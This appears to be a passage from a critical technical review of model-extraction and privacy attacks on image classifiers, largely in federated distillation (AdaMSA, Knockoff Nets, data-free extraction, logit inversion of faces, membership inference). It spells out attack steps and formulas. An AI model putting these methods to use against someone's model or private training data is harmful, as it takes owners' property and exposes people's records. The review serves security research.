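Ahamed and colleagues write that the best of these copies, at 76.12%, closely matches a baseline of 76.52%. But they also report an accuracy of 82.39% for the ten-client ResNet victim, more than 6 points above the copy.

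Pre-training makes it harder to separate what the attacker took from the victim and what it already had. A network trained on many photographs of animals can distinguish fur from feathers before the attacker sends any queries, and the victim may need to supply little more than the names of the classes. The comparison in the table holds the victim's answers fixed and varies the starting point, so the gain measures the value of pre-training. To measure how much the victim's answers contribute, a tester would have to fine-tune the same pre-trained network on the same images with labels from another source. Ahamed and colleagues also do not name the data used for pre-training, so readers cannot check how much it overlapped with CIFAR-10.

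If the victim and the copy start from the same public network, some of their agreement may come from that network. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) suggests how much this can matter. The researchers tested Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries the victim with a large set of unrelated photographs and fine-tunes a pre-trained network on the answers. Against a pre-trained CIFAR-10 victim with 94.6% accuracy, the copy reached 88.2%. Against a smaller victim trained from scratch, with 84.5% accuracy, it reached 61.4%. For traffic signs, the copy reached 94.8% with a pre-trained victim and 54.5% with one trained from scratch.

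The victims trained from scratch also had a different architecture from the copy, which could explain part of the drop. But when Atli and colleagues attacked the pre-trained CIFAR-10 victim using a different pre-trained architecture, the copy still reached 82.9%. Shared pre-training therefore seems to have mattered more than a shared architecture.

### How realistic is the attacker?

Atli and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Real Threat or Boogeyman?", had further reasons to doubt the Knockoff Nets attack, which assumes that the victim returns a full list of probabilities. When the victim returned only its top class, the accuracy of a copied classifier for 200 bird species fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, although that of a traffic-sign copy barely changed (92.4% to 91.6%). Poorly chosen queries also made the copies worse. Using retina scans to query models trained on other subjects produced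 copies with 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy.

They still think an attacker who knows the victim's task and has plenty of unlabelled data of the same kind can copy a complex model effectively and send queries that look like any customer's. They consider such an attacker strong but realistic, since public datasets and data vendors cover most subjects.

Later papers give different impressions of how common that situation is. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls extraction a systemic threat to models offered as a service, pointing to attacks on language models, driving systems and financial models. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about how many queries an attacker can make. It cites a survey of deployed systems in which outsiders could not query most models at all, and some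 models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100, though unlimited access was the second most frequent answer. Most of the published experiments it reviewed used up to 50,000 queries, and attacks without any real data usually needed millions. The two positions are compatible because attacks can work on many kinds of model even if most owners don't let outsiders query theirs.

Query limits are less reassuring in distributed learning because the protocol gives participants the victim's answers, and participants often hold data similar to the victim's. The attacker that Atli and colleagues considered strongest is therefore more like a consortium partner than an anonymous customer. A partner has less of an advantage when the shared inputs differ from the victim's private data, as in Roche's case.

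### What a published attack should report

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few could be compared fairly. They sorted the papers by what the attacker knew about the victim's data, outputs and architecture, which gives 24 possible combinations. No combination contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter contained none. Only 18 papers stated whether the copy had started from pre-trained weights, and only seven stated this for the victim.

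Their recommendations begin before the experiment. Researchers should state:

- what data the attacker has, and whether it overlaps with the victim's training or test data
- what the victim returns, and whether the attacker knows its architecture
- which models are pre-trained, and on what
- the query budget, ideally including any validation inputs that the victim labelled.

By their classification, Ahamed and colleagues' attacker has "original" data, the most favourable kind, because its images come from the same distribution as the victim's. They acknowledge that others might classify such a split differently.

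Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity along with the victim's accuracy, because a copy with 73% accuracy is close to a victim with 77% but far from one with 95%. Researchers should leave a standard test set unmodified, since taking attack data from it makes results hard to compare. They should also relate the number of queries to the difficulty of the task, for example by dividing it by the size of the victim's training set. Ahamed and colleagues' largest attack on CIFAR-10 used one query per training image.

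Some papers also report transferability, the share of inputs crafted to fool the copy that also fool the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues found that these scores were not comparable, because the permitted change to each image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across papers, and larger changes fool models more easily.

They also ask for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an attack at a time to see what it contributes, and for comparisons with earlier attacks that make the same assumptions. These comparisons can show that one attack beats another, but all the attacks use the victim's answers. A researcher could follow this advice and still not know how well the attacker would have done without those answers, unless one of the ablations replaces them with labels from another source.

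## Copying a client's model from the predictions it shares

In federated distillation, the server receives every client's logits on the public dataset each round. Wan and colleagues tested whether the server can use a client's logits to copy its model. They call their method the Adaptive Model Stealing Attack (AdaMSA) and believe they are the first to analyse this risk both in theory and by experiment.

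The server in these tests is semi-honest and cannot choose the public inputs. It has only those inputs, without labels, and the victim's logits for them from each round.

### How AdaMSA uses past rounds

The obvious way to build the copy is to train it on the logits from the final round. But a client's logits shift between rounds, as the client trains alternately on the shared average and on its private data. Wan and colleagues treat neighbouring rounds as different views of the same model and combine them. For each public input, the copy's training target after round T is

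p̂ᵀ = Σₜ (t / Z) pᵗ, with t running from T − T₀ to T

Here pᵗ is the victim's logits in round t, and T₀ is the number of earlier rounds to include. Z is the sum of the round numbers, so the weights add up to 1.

Later rounds get more weight because there is less to learn from a model early in training. The main experiments use T₀ = 3, which covers the current round and the three before it. In round 10, Z = 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34, and the weights are 7/34, 8/34, 9/34 and 10/34. If the victim's logits for "car" on some image were 3.0, 3.4, 4.2 and 4.0 in those rounds, the target would be 3.7. By round 30, the weights range only from 27/114 to 30/114, so the target is close to a plain average of the last four rounds.

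The server then trains the copy by gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy between this target and the copy's output. Averaging the four rounds would cut the variance of their random errors to about a quarter if those errors were independent. Each round's model builds on the previous one, so the errors probably aren't independent and the reduction is likely to be smaller.

Repeated rounds can make the attacker's query budget look larger than it is. In one setting, the clients made predictions on the same 10,000 images for 30 rounds, which gave the server 300,000 lists of logits per client. But these show the server how the victim behaves on only 10,000 images, at 30 stages of training, whereas a customer who sent 300,000 different images would see how it behaves on all of them. With T₀ = 3, AdaMSA uses only the logits from the last four stages for its final copy and merges them into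 10,000 targets.

AdaMSA also needs the same inputs to appear in successive rounds. FedMD draws a random 5,000 public inputs per round, so a given input may be missing from some of the last four rounds. A server could still average whatever predictions it has, and if the public dataset is large, it would collect predictions on more distinct inputs. The number of distinct public inputs is probably more useful for judging exposure than the number of rounds.

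### How accurate the copies were

The experiments used two private datasets, each split evenly among ten clients. Each client received 30 labelled images in the runs on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and 1,000 in the runs on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The EMNIST runs lasted 10 rounds and the SVHN runs 30. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three repeats.

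| Private data | Public images | Victim | Copy, last round only | Copy, AdaMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | EMNIST | 83.43 | 80.10 | 83.79 |
| EMNIST | MNIST | 82.97 | 79.43 | 82.68 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 71.11 | 68.77 | 71.25 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 53.57 | 52.21 | 53.78 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.14 | 51.17 | 53.54 |

Wan and colleagues describe the public data behind the first row's figures, 83.43% and 83.79%, in two conflicting ways. They introduce the EMNIST setting as one that uses MNIST digits for public data, which suggests that these are the MNIST figures. But they also define these "unprotected" runs as ones whose public images come from the private dataset itself, with the labels removed. By that definition, the MNIST figures are in the second row. The difference matters little for MNIST and EMNIST, which look much alike, but a great deal for SVHN.

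AdaMSA's copies beat the victim or came within 0.3 points of it in every row of the results. Wan and colleagues attribute the copies' better scores to a form of self-distillation, in which a model trained on another's outputs generalises better than its teacher. Most of these leads are too small to need an explanation, since differences of less than a point probably mean little. The SVHN run with SVHN public images appears twice in the results, as the baseline for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet. The victim scored 71.11% both times, but the copy scored 71.25% in one and 72.13% in the other.

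The lead over the last-round attack is larger, at 1.6 to 3.7 points in the table. Wan and colleagues' headline figure of 4.00 points comes from a run in which clients added Laplace noise to their logits. In that run, averaging over rounds would also remove some of the noise.

Wan and colleagues also tested a version of the protocol in which clients contact the server only once. With a single round there is nothing to average, so AdaMSA and the last-round attack should do about equally well, but AdaMSA's copies scored 2 to 2.5 points higher in all three settings. Unless these runs actually had several rounds, something other than the victim's history, such as how the copies were trained, may explain part of AdaMSA's lead in the other tests too.

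When the clients exchanged predictions on unrelated public images, CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, the copy again matched the victim, but the victim's own accuracy had fallen from 71.11% to 53.57%. The unrelated data limited what the server could steal, but only because it made the collaboration less useful to everyone in it.

Even so, 53.78% is far above the 10% that guessing would give on ten digits. The copy's training images contained no house numbers and the server had no labels, so whatever the copy knew about digits must have come from the logits. This resembles the test in which Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one, though here the copy had seen no digits at all. The result is hard to reconcile with Atli and colleagues' finding that poorly chosen queries ruin a copy. A possible reason for the difference is that the clients also trained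 on the CIFAR-10 images, using the shared average as the target. The victim was therefore trained partly on the same inputs as the copy, unlike a model that an outside customer queries.

### Varying the window, the data and the architecture

Wan and colleagues varied the number of earlier rounds in the target, using SVHN images as public data. The figures are again accuracies in percent.

| Earlier rounds included (T₀) | First series | Second series |
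|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.99 | 69.68 |
| 1 | 70.11 | 70.51 |
| 2 | 70.40 | 71.88 |
| 3 | 71.25 | 72.13 |
| 4 | 71.09 | 71.88 |

The steady rise up to T₀ = 3 is better evidence that history helps than any single comparison. Wan and colleagues attribute the drop at T₀ = 4 to insufficiently trained early rounds. But the round added at T₀ = 4 is round 26 of 30, which is late in training, and the drop of 0.16 to 0.25 points is well within the spread between repeats. The curve may level off at about three earlier rounds.

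They also divided the SVHN images unevenly, so that some clients had many examples of certain digits and few of others. In the most uneven split, the victim's accuracy fell to 63.99% and the copy's to 64.02%. With the same split and CIFAR-10 as public data, the victim's accuracy fell to 47.30% and the copy's to 47.57%.

Finally, Wan and colleagues varied the victim's architecture without giving the server any information about it. When the victim was AlexNet, an eight-layer network, it scored 75.10% and the copy scored 75.33%. With five smaller networks as victims, the copy scored between 1.8 points lower and 0.1 points higher than the victim. It trailed most, at 69.33% against 71.11%, when the victim was a two-layer network of the same design as the copy. Wan and colleagues say that their main results use this victim, but the 71.25% in those results matches their figure for a three-layer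 victim. Either way, a server doesn't seem to need information about the client's architecture to copy its model, at least for small image classifiers.

### How much did the server gain from the victim?

All these figures are accuracies. Wan and colleagues don't report fidelity, which is how often the copy and the victim make the same prediction, and similar accuracies barely constrain it. A victim with 71.11% accuracy and a copy with 71.25% could agree on as few as 42% of test images or on nearly all of them. For the pair trained on CIFAR-10 images, the minimum agreement is 7%. The true figures are surely far above these minimums, but the published numbers don't show whether the copies reproduced the victim's particular mistakes.

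The experiments also lack a control student trained on the average of all clients' logits. If that student scored 71%, the server would have gained no accuracy by singling out one client. It might well do so, because all ten clients in the main tests had the same kind of data. Their models should differ mainly by chance, and the average of ten such models is usually a better teacher than any one of them.

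Some evidence shows how much a client's model gains from the other clients. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients and compared local training with several protocols. With a nearly even split, accuracy rose from 54.59% under local training to 71.31% under DS-FL, a protocol whose public data needs no labels. With a very uneven split, it rose from 22.75% to 45.01%. A client's finished model thus owes much of its accuracy to predictions that the server has already received and combined. Copying that model would reproduce much of this shared knowledge along with whatever is private.

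Comparing the copy with the average would be most informative when the data is split unevenly. A client that holds most of the examples of one digit has a model that the average cannot replace, and it also has the most to lose from being copied. AdaMSA's copies roughly matched their victims' accuracy on uneven data, which suggests that the attack can capture more than the consensus. But the published accuracies do not separate the classes that the victim's model classified unusually well from the others.

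The victim models were also weak, and the tasks were small. In the EMNIST tests, each client had three labelled images per class, and a server with its own EMNIST images could label 30 of them by hand in a few minutes. Labelling 1,000 house numbers would take perhaps an hour or two. These conditions are reasonable for showing that the attack works, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work on a hospital's diagnostic model or a drug company's chemistry model, where the copy might fall further behind a stronger victim.

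AdaMSA shows that a semi-honest server can train a model about as accurate as the client's from the client's logits alone. The most convincing evidence comes from tests with unrelated public images, where the server had no other source of information about digits. AdaMSA does not show how much of that accuracy the server could have reached without this client.

### What the theoretical bound proves

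Wan and colleagues also derive a bound on the risk. They imagine a mixed public dataset in which a share α of the inputs comes from the same source as the private data and the rest from an unrelated source. Let ε_mix(h) be the error rate of a model h on the mixed data and ε_priv(h) its error rate on private data, both measured against correct labels. Then

|ε_mix(h) − ε_priv(h)| ≤ (1 − α)(½d + λ)

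The term d measures how much the two sources differ, based on how often models of a given type disagree on them. Any two such models have one rate of disagreement on private inputs and another on unrelated ones. The term d is twice the largest gap between these rates over all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. The term λ is the lowest combined error that a single model of this type can achieve on the two sources. If λ is large, no model of this type has low error on both.

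The proof starts from the error on the mixed data, which is α times the error on private data plus (1 − α) times the error on unrelated data. Subtracting the error on private data leaves (1 − α) times the difference between the errors on unrelated and private data. A known result on transferring models between datasets limits that difference to ½d + λ.

Suppose α = 0.5, d = 0.8 and λ = 0.1. The bound is then 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.25. A copy with an error rate of 30% on the mixed data would have an error rate between 5% and 55% on private data.

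The bound therefore limits how far a model's performance can change between the two datasets, but it isn't a lower bound on leakage. The victim does not appear in the formula, which holds for every model of the type, including one that has never received any logits. When α = 1, the bound is zero because the public and private data come from the same source, so even a poor model performs the same on both. The theorem does not prove Wan and colleagues' inference that more of the private model leaks as α rises, but their experiments support it, since both the clients' accuracy and the copy's rose with α.

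Using correct labels causes another difficulty in the test with CIFAR-10 as public data. The models sort images into ten digits, and a photograph of a frog has no correct digit, so it is unclear what the error on such images, or λ, would mean.

The result at the start of the proof would give a more useful statement if one applied it to the victim and the copy directly. Let F_mix be the share of mixed public inputs on which the two agree, and F_priv the share of private inputs. If both models belong to the type that defines d, then

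F_priv ≥ F_mix − (1 − α) · ½d

This guarantee concerns fidelity and doesn't require correct labels. The server could estimate F_mix itself by holding back some public inputs from the copy's training. With 95% agreement and the values above, fidelity on private data would be at least 75%. With entirely unrelated public data and a flexible type of network, d could be close to 2, and the guarantee would be empty. The success with CIFAR-10 images would then be an experimental finding without a theoretical explanation.

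### Earlier attacks that recover training images

Researchers had already shown that logits can expose a client's training data as well as its model. *Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) presented the Paired-Logits Inversion attack on clients that train models to recognise people in private photographs. The server uses the clients' predictions on public images to reconstruct the faces in those photographs.

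The attack depends on a gap in confidence. A client's model is surer of itself on its private images than a model that has never seen them. The server exploits this in four steps:

1. It trains its own model on the public dataset.
2. For each public image of a person who is not a target, it pairs its own model's output with the client's. It then trains an inversion network to reconstruct the image from the pair.
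3. It works out which pair of outputs a private photograph of the target person would be likely to produce.
4. It feeds that pair to the inversion network, which returns a face.

The third step has an exact solution. For target person j, the server looks for the outputs that maximise

p_client(j) + p_server(j) + a · H(p_server)

where H is the entropy of the server model's output, which is high when the model is unsure, and a is a weight. The best client output puts all its probability on person j. The best server output gives person j the probability e^(1/a) / (J − 1 + e^(1/a)), where J is the number of people, and divides the rest equally. With 200 people and a = 0.2, for example, the server's model would give the target 43%.

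The server also needs the public dataset to include some images of the target people. In the experiments, these were blurred photographs (FaceScrub), photographs of the people when they were younger (LAG) or photographs with a face mask added (LFW). When the public images had labels, the server used image-translation networks to sharpen the images, age the faces or remove the masks, and then steered the reconstruction towards the resulting images.

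Takahashi and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it resembled the average of the target's private photographs more than the average for any other person, private or public. The table shows success rates in percent for 200 target people and ten clients. The second number in each cell is the rate for an older inversion method that does not pair the outputs.

| Protocol | FaceScrub (blurred) | LAG (young) | LFW (masked) |
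|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 74.5 / 7.0 | 63.5 / 0.0 | 79.0 / 10.0 |
| DS-FL | 62.5 / 2.0 | 15.0 / 6.5 | 15.5 / 17.5 |
| FedGEMS | 20.0 / 0.5 | 26.5 / 0.0 | 71.5 / 9.5 |

FedGEMS is a variant of FedMD with a larger model on the server. Takahashi and colleagues write that their attack beat the older one in every setting, but in their results it did not do so for DS-FL on masked faces. DS-FL uses unlabelled public data, so the server had to start from a single average face instead of a separate image for each target.

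A separate test measured how much the attack gains from pairing the client's output with the server's. Under FedMD, the client's output alone gave success rates of 55.5%, 57.0% and 71.5% on the three datasets. Adding the server's output and its uncertainty raised these to 70.0%, 65.5% and 76.5%. Much of the attack's success therefore came from the client's confidence, and comparing the two models added 5 to 14.5 points.

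The resulting faces are typical images of a person, not copies of particular photographs, and Takahashi and colleagues describe this as a limitation. The attack also requires blurred or masked images of the targets, which is a demanding condition. It is realistic when people's faces are already online in some form, but less so for medical scans, because the server is unlikely to have a degraded scan of each patient.

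*Privacy Leakage from Logits Attack and Its Defense in Federated Distillation* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents L-Attack, which adapts a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator makes images and a discriminator scores them. In L-Attack, the server runs the generator and uses the victim's model as the discriminator without the victim's knowledge. In an attacking round, the server mixes generated images into the public dataset, reads the victim's logits for them, and adjusts the generator to make images that the victim's model assigns more confidently to the target class.

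Normally, training a generator requires the gradient of the discriminator's error with respect to each pixel, which the server cannot compute without the model. L-Attack estimates it by sending slightly altered versions of each generated image x:

∂L/∂x ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ d · [f(x + εuᵢ) − f(x)] / ε · uᵢ

Here f is the error computed from the victim's output, d is the number of pixels, ε is a small step (0.1 in the tests), and each uᵢ is a random direction. Xiao and colleagues used 5, 10 or 20 directions, depending on the dataset. This is far fewer than the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so each estimate is rough and the generator needs many of them.

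The server in Xiao and colleagues' attack is malicious in the usual sense, although they call it semi-honest. In attacking rounds, it sends the victim's own logits back to the victim as if they were the average of all clients' logits, and the public dataset contains generated images. A client that checked its inputs might notice. AdaMSA involves no such deception.

In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests, each client held two classes, and the public dataset contained no images of the victim's classes. The generator still produced recognisable digits, shirts and shoes. It also produced faces when trained against a face-recognition model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, although the server had only dummy public images. Xiao and colleagues used an existing image network to extract feature vectors from the generated and private images, then compared them. The cosine similarity,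 which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.96 for MNIST, 0.92 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.95 for CelebA.

The baseline for these figures is random noise, which scored between −0.62 and −0.33. Almost any face resembles another face more than it resembles noise, so the CelebA score does not show that the server recovered a particular person's features. A better control would compare the generated face with faces from other clients. The experimenters also kept training until the generated images met their requirements, and they acknowledge that L-Attack does not fully reproduce the original data. The images are good evidence that the server can learn what a private class looks like, but for digits and shoes that is not very sensitive. Adding Laplace noise to the logits stopped the attack only in some cases.

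### Copies as a tool for testing membership

Shi and colleagues (2025) connect model copying more directly with leaks of training data, because they copy the client's model as a step towards finding out whether a particular record was in its training data. Their server is similar to AdaMSA's, but it can choose public inputs and so have the client make a prediction on that record.

The server trains 32 copies of the client's model, each on a random 80% of the public inputs for that round. The copies learn the client's general behaviour from its outputs but are not trained on its private records. For the record under test, the server takes each copy's probability p for the correct label, converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a normal distribution to the 32 values. If the value from the client's model is far above this distribution, the record was probably in its training data. For example,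 if the copies average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the client's model gives 2.5, its value is three standard deviations above the copies' average.

On CIFAR-10 under DS-FL, with data split almost evenly among clients, the server identified 35.76% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With CIFAR-100 as the public data, it identified 34.61%, and the clients' accuracy was only about two points lower. Using related but different public data therefore offered little protection in this test. The attack was weaker when the clients' data was very uneven (12.89%) and nearly useless on Fashion-MNIST (1.85%, where guessing would give 1%). It also weakened over later rounds before levelling off. The published record carries a badge indicating that reviewers reproduced results from the researchers' code and data.

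This attack works because the copies imitate the client's model well on records it has not seen, but less well on some of the records it was trained on. Measuring fidelity on ordinary test images would not reveal this difference, so a copy that looks nearly perfect by that measure may still lack what the client's model has memorised. This gives the model's owner some protection, but it does not protect the people whose records were used for training, since the server can compare the copy's answers with the client's real ones.

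A client's average prediction also reveals which classes the client has the most data for. Shi and colleagues estimated each client's class proportions by averaging its output probabilities over public images spread evenly across the classes. On CIFAR-10 with a moderately uneven split under DS-FL, the KL divergence between their estimate and the true proportions was 0.10, compared with 0.66 for random guesses. Even without copying the model, a competitor might use this to learn, for example, which diseases a hospital mostly treats.

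### Clients and neighbours as attackers

A client can attack too, and Shi and colleagues summarise three earlier attacks of this kind, all of which test membership. FD-Leaks reached up to 75% balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 50%, and MIA-FedDL reached 67.0%. GradDiff, which a server can also use, reached 67.06% and 79.07% against two other protocols on CIFAR-10. These attacks require the attacker to have data like the victim's, and Shi and colleagues doubt that they would work well when clients' data differs a lot. These accuracies also don't measure how well a client can copy another client's model, which would be harder with only an average to learn from.

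A client in a peer-to-peer network doesn't face this obstacle. *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (2026) describes a design without a server or a common clock, in which peers send their class probabilities directly to their neighbours. Anyone who received a neighbour's probabilities on the same public inputs several times could apply AdaMSA's averaging almost unchanged. The lack of fixed rounds would matter little, because the attacker could average the last few answers it received.

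Designers of such systems have begun to treat neighbours as possible adversaries. *Knowledge Distillation for Collaborative Learning in Distributed Communications and Sensing* (2026) warns, without testing this, that the risks of leakage and tampering are particularly pronounced in decentralised distillation. *TallyTrain* (2026), which proposes that peers exchange only their top class, considers an adversary that joins as a peer, listens in on the network or colludes with a minority of the other peers. It gives an upper limit on what each public input can reveal. With C classes, full probabilities take 32C bits, while a top class carries at most log₂ C bits. For ten classes, these come to 320 bits and about 3.3 bits respectively.

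These limits measure how much information is sent, not how good a copy would be. Many of the 320 bits encode decimal places that a copy doesn't need. Atli and colleagues' tests with bird and traffic-sign classifiers showed that the amount of information sent is only loosely related to the quality of the copy. *TallyTrain* therefore claims no formal privacy guarantee.

Peer-to-peer distillation also makes it harder to say what counts as copying. In the gossip design, each exchange trains peer i to bring its predictions closer to those of its neighbour j, with a gradient proportional to pᵢ − pⱼ. The measure of progress is the average squared distance between each peer's predictions and the mean of all peers' predictions. If that distance reached zero, all peers would make the same predictions on the shared inputs, and a peer could have private behaviour left to steal only on other inputs, such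 as those that resemble its own data.

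## Copying when the attacker chooses the inputs

AdaMSA's server could use only the public inputs the protocol supplied. An attacker who chooses the inputs can learn more from each answer. Two kinds of attacker can do this. One queries a finished federated model, either as an outside user or as a client whose consortium keeps the parameters on a server. The other is a server in federated distillation that selects or generates the public dataset during training.

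The techniques come from research on ordinary prediction services, and unless stated otherwise, the accuracy figures below are for victims that one party trained centrally. The difference between central and federated training probably matters little to someone querying a finished model, since Ahamed and colleagues copied both kinds of classifier about equally well. It matters more when the server is the attacker, because its victim is still changing and answers only once per round.

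### Querying with photographs from elsewhere

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, considered an attacker who doesn't know the victim's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker picks a large collection of images, such as the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet.
2. It sends a random selection to the victim and records the probabilities that come back.
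3. It takes a network already trained on ImageNet and trains it further to reproduce those probabilities.

Most of these photographs are unrelated to the victim's task, but a classifier of 200 bird species has to divide its probability among those species even for a picture of a teapot. Those probabilities presumably reflect which shapes and textures the victim associates with which birds, and the copy can learn the same associations from many such outputs.

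Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet queries. The table compares their accuracies with the original ones, in percent. All victims and copies were ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Victim's task | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Original: victim / copy | Repeat: victim / copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 42% | 78.8 / 75.4 | 74.6 / 72.2 |
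| Bird species | 200 | 1% | 76.5 / 68.0 | 77.2 / 70.9 |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 5 | 0% | 58.1 / 47.7 | 71.1 / 53.5 |

The result for general objects is the least informative, because the copy's starting network had already learned many of the same classes from ImageNet's labels. The bird result is more convincing, although ImageNet contains other birds. For retina scans, the original test set had 200 images in each of five classes, so guessing would give 20%. The copy had therefore learned something about eye disease from everyday photographs, but it was still wrong about half the time and would be of little use to a clinic.

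Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial image-analysis service and put the cost of a reasonable copy at as little as $30.

A copy trained on random photographs can be weak on some classes. When Atli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, the victim labelled few of the ImageNet photographs as horses. The copy recognised 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 96%, but was only two points behind on cars. An attacker copying a diagnostic model might have the same problem with rare diseases, and it might not show in the overall accuracy.

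### How far away can the query images be?

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of images matters. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier and an SVHN house-number classifier using at most 50,000 distinct images from various sources, and also tried random noise. The table gives the copies' accuracy in percent.

| Query images | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5) | SVHN victim (96.2) |
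|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 93.5 | not tested |
| SVHN house numbers | 66.6 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| MNIST digits | 37.2 | 89.5 |
| Random noise | 10.0 | 84.1 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier was hard to copy using images unlike its training data, but almost any inputs worked for the SVHN classifier. Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task, which a network can learn even from a classifier's outputs on random inputs.

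This helps to explain Wan and colleagues' finding that AdaMSA's copy learned to read house numbers from logits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its success with unrelated images may owe more to the ease of the task than to federated distillation. The clients had also trained on those photographs, which could have helped, but Truong and colleagues' copy came within 0.2 points of a victim that had not trained on them. A server with equally unrelated images might do much worse against a classifier with a harder task.

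Distant images are even less useful when the victim's answers don't include probabilities. In Atli and colleagues' tests, returning only the top class reduced the copy's accuracy from 68.5% to 41.9% for general objects, from 71.1% to 53.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 54.7% for retina scans. The number of classes seems to explain only part of these losses. Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to it and describe the loss for victims with few classes as low or zero, but the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign copy lost less than one point with 43.

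### Selecting the most informative inputs

An attacker with a limited query budget would rather not spend it on images that teach the copy nothing. Active learning, a set of methods for reducing the cost of labelling data, offers a way to choose. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Pal and colleagues (2020) with using it to pick informative public images for model extraction. A simple version works as follows:

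1. The attacker queries a small random batch and trains a first copy.
2. It runs this copy on all the remaining images.
3. It sends the victim the images about which the copy is least sure.
4. It retrains the copy with the new answers and repeats.

A common measure of certainty is the margin between the two highest probabilities. If the copy gives an image 0.48 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", the margin is 0.03, and the copy will probably learn something from the victim's answer. An image with 0.97 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog" is less useful. Computing the margins requires no queries to the victim, so an attacker could examine a million images and send only a thousand. Choosing images with small margins can still waste queries on images that are ambiguous only because they are blurred.

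Orekondy and colleagues' adaptive strategy instead learns which categories of image are worth sending. It arranges ImageNet's 1,000 categories in a tree and gives each a score H, which determines the probability π of drawing from that category. After a query from category z earns a reward r, the score changes to

H(z) + α (r − r̄)(1 − π(z))

where r̄ is the average recent reward and α is the step size. A better-than-average reward makes the category more likely to come up again. The reward has up to three parts:

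- **Certainty:** the margin between the victim's two highest probabilities.
- **Diversity:** a bonus when the victim's answers shift towards classes that it named less often before.
- **Loss:** the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the copy's, which is high when the copy imitates the victim badly.

The certainty reward favours images that get a confident answer from the victim, whereas the margin rule above selects images that get an uncertain answer from the copy. Confidence is useful here because this attacker doesn't know the victim's task, and a confident answer suggests that an image resembles the training data. A hospital attacking a consortium of similar hospitals already knows what the inputs look like, so it would probably gain more from the loss reward.

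The evidence that adaptive selection helps is limited. Orekondy and colleagues claim that it makes better use of queries only in certain settings, and *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes that the strategy had no official code and had to be rebuilt from its description. The 2023 paper also tests how much extra ImageNet queries help attackers who already hold some data like the victim's. The gain was significant when attackers had little such data, especially for indoor scenes and general objects. Unrelated public images would probably add much less for a consortium partner with plenty of its own records.

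Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a benchmark. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it with adaptive selection as one of its two standard attacks.

### Generating inputs on which the models disagree

Truong and colleagues developed an attack for cases where the attacker has no suitable images at all. A generator G turns random numbers z into images. The copy C learns to match the victim M on these images, while the generator learns to make images on which the two disagree:

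min over C, max over G of E[ L(M(G(z)), C(G(z))) ]

Here E is the average over random z, and L measures the disagreement. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new kinds of images that the copy still gets wrong. The images don't need to look like anything recognizable, and those from late in the CIFAR-10 attack did not resemble the victim's training photographs.

The obvious choice for L would be KL divergence, but Truong and colleagues used the ℓ1 distance between the two models' logits:

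L = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

where vᵢ and sᵢ are the victim's and the copy's logits for class i. Their reason concerns the signal that reaches the generator. Near the end of an attack, the two models' probabilities differ only by small relative amounts δᵢ. In the gradient of KL divergence with respect to the image, each class's term is multiplied by its δᵢ, so the signal fades as the copy improves. In the gradient of the ℓ1 distance, the corresponding factor is the sign of vᵢ − sᵢ, which stays at +1 or −1 however small the gap becomes.

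Truong and colleagues present this argument as a hypothesis, not a proof. The ℓ1 gradient can also shrink, because it depends on how differently the two models' logits respond to a change in the image. In their measurements it shrank more slowly, and switching from KL divergence to ℓ1 raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

Most services return probabilities. The logarithms of these probabilities differ from the logits by a constant for each image. The victims' logits averaged almost exactly zero across classes, so subtracting the mean of each image's logarithms removes the constant. The average error in the recovered logits was below 0.00002 with this correction and about 4 to 5 without it. The CIFAR-10 copy reached only 73.2% accuracy without the correction. The method needs precise values for even the smallest probabilities, and rounding many of them to zero would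 break it because zero has no logarithm.

### What the gradient estimate costs

To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when an image changes. The attacker can calculate the copy's contribution to this change but not the victim's. Truong and colleagues therefore use the same estimate as L-Attack, nudging the image in m random directions and dividing each change in the disagreement by the step size. They used a step of 0.001, compared with 0.1 in L-Attack.

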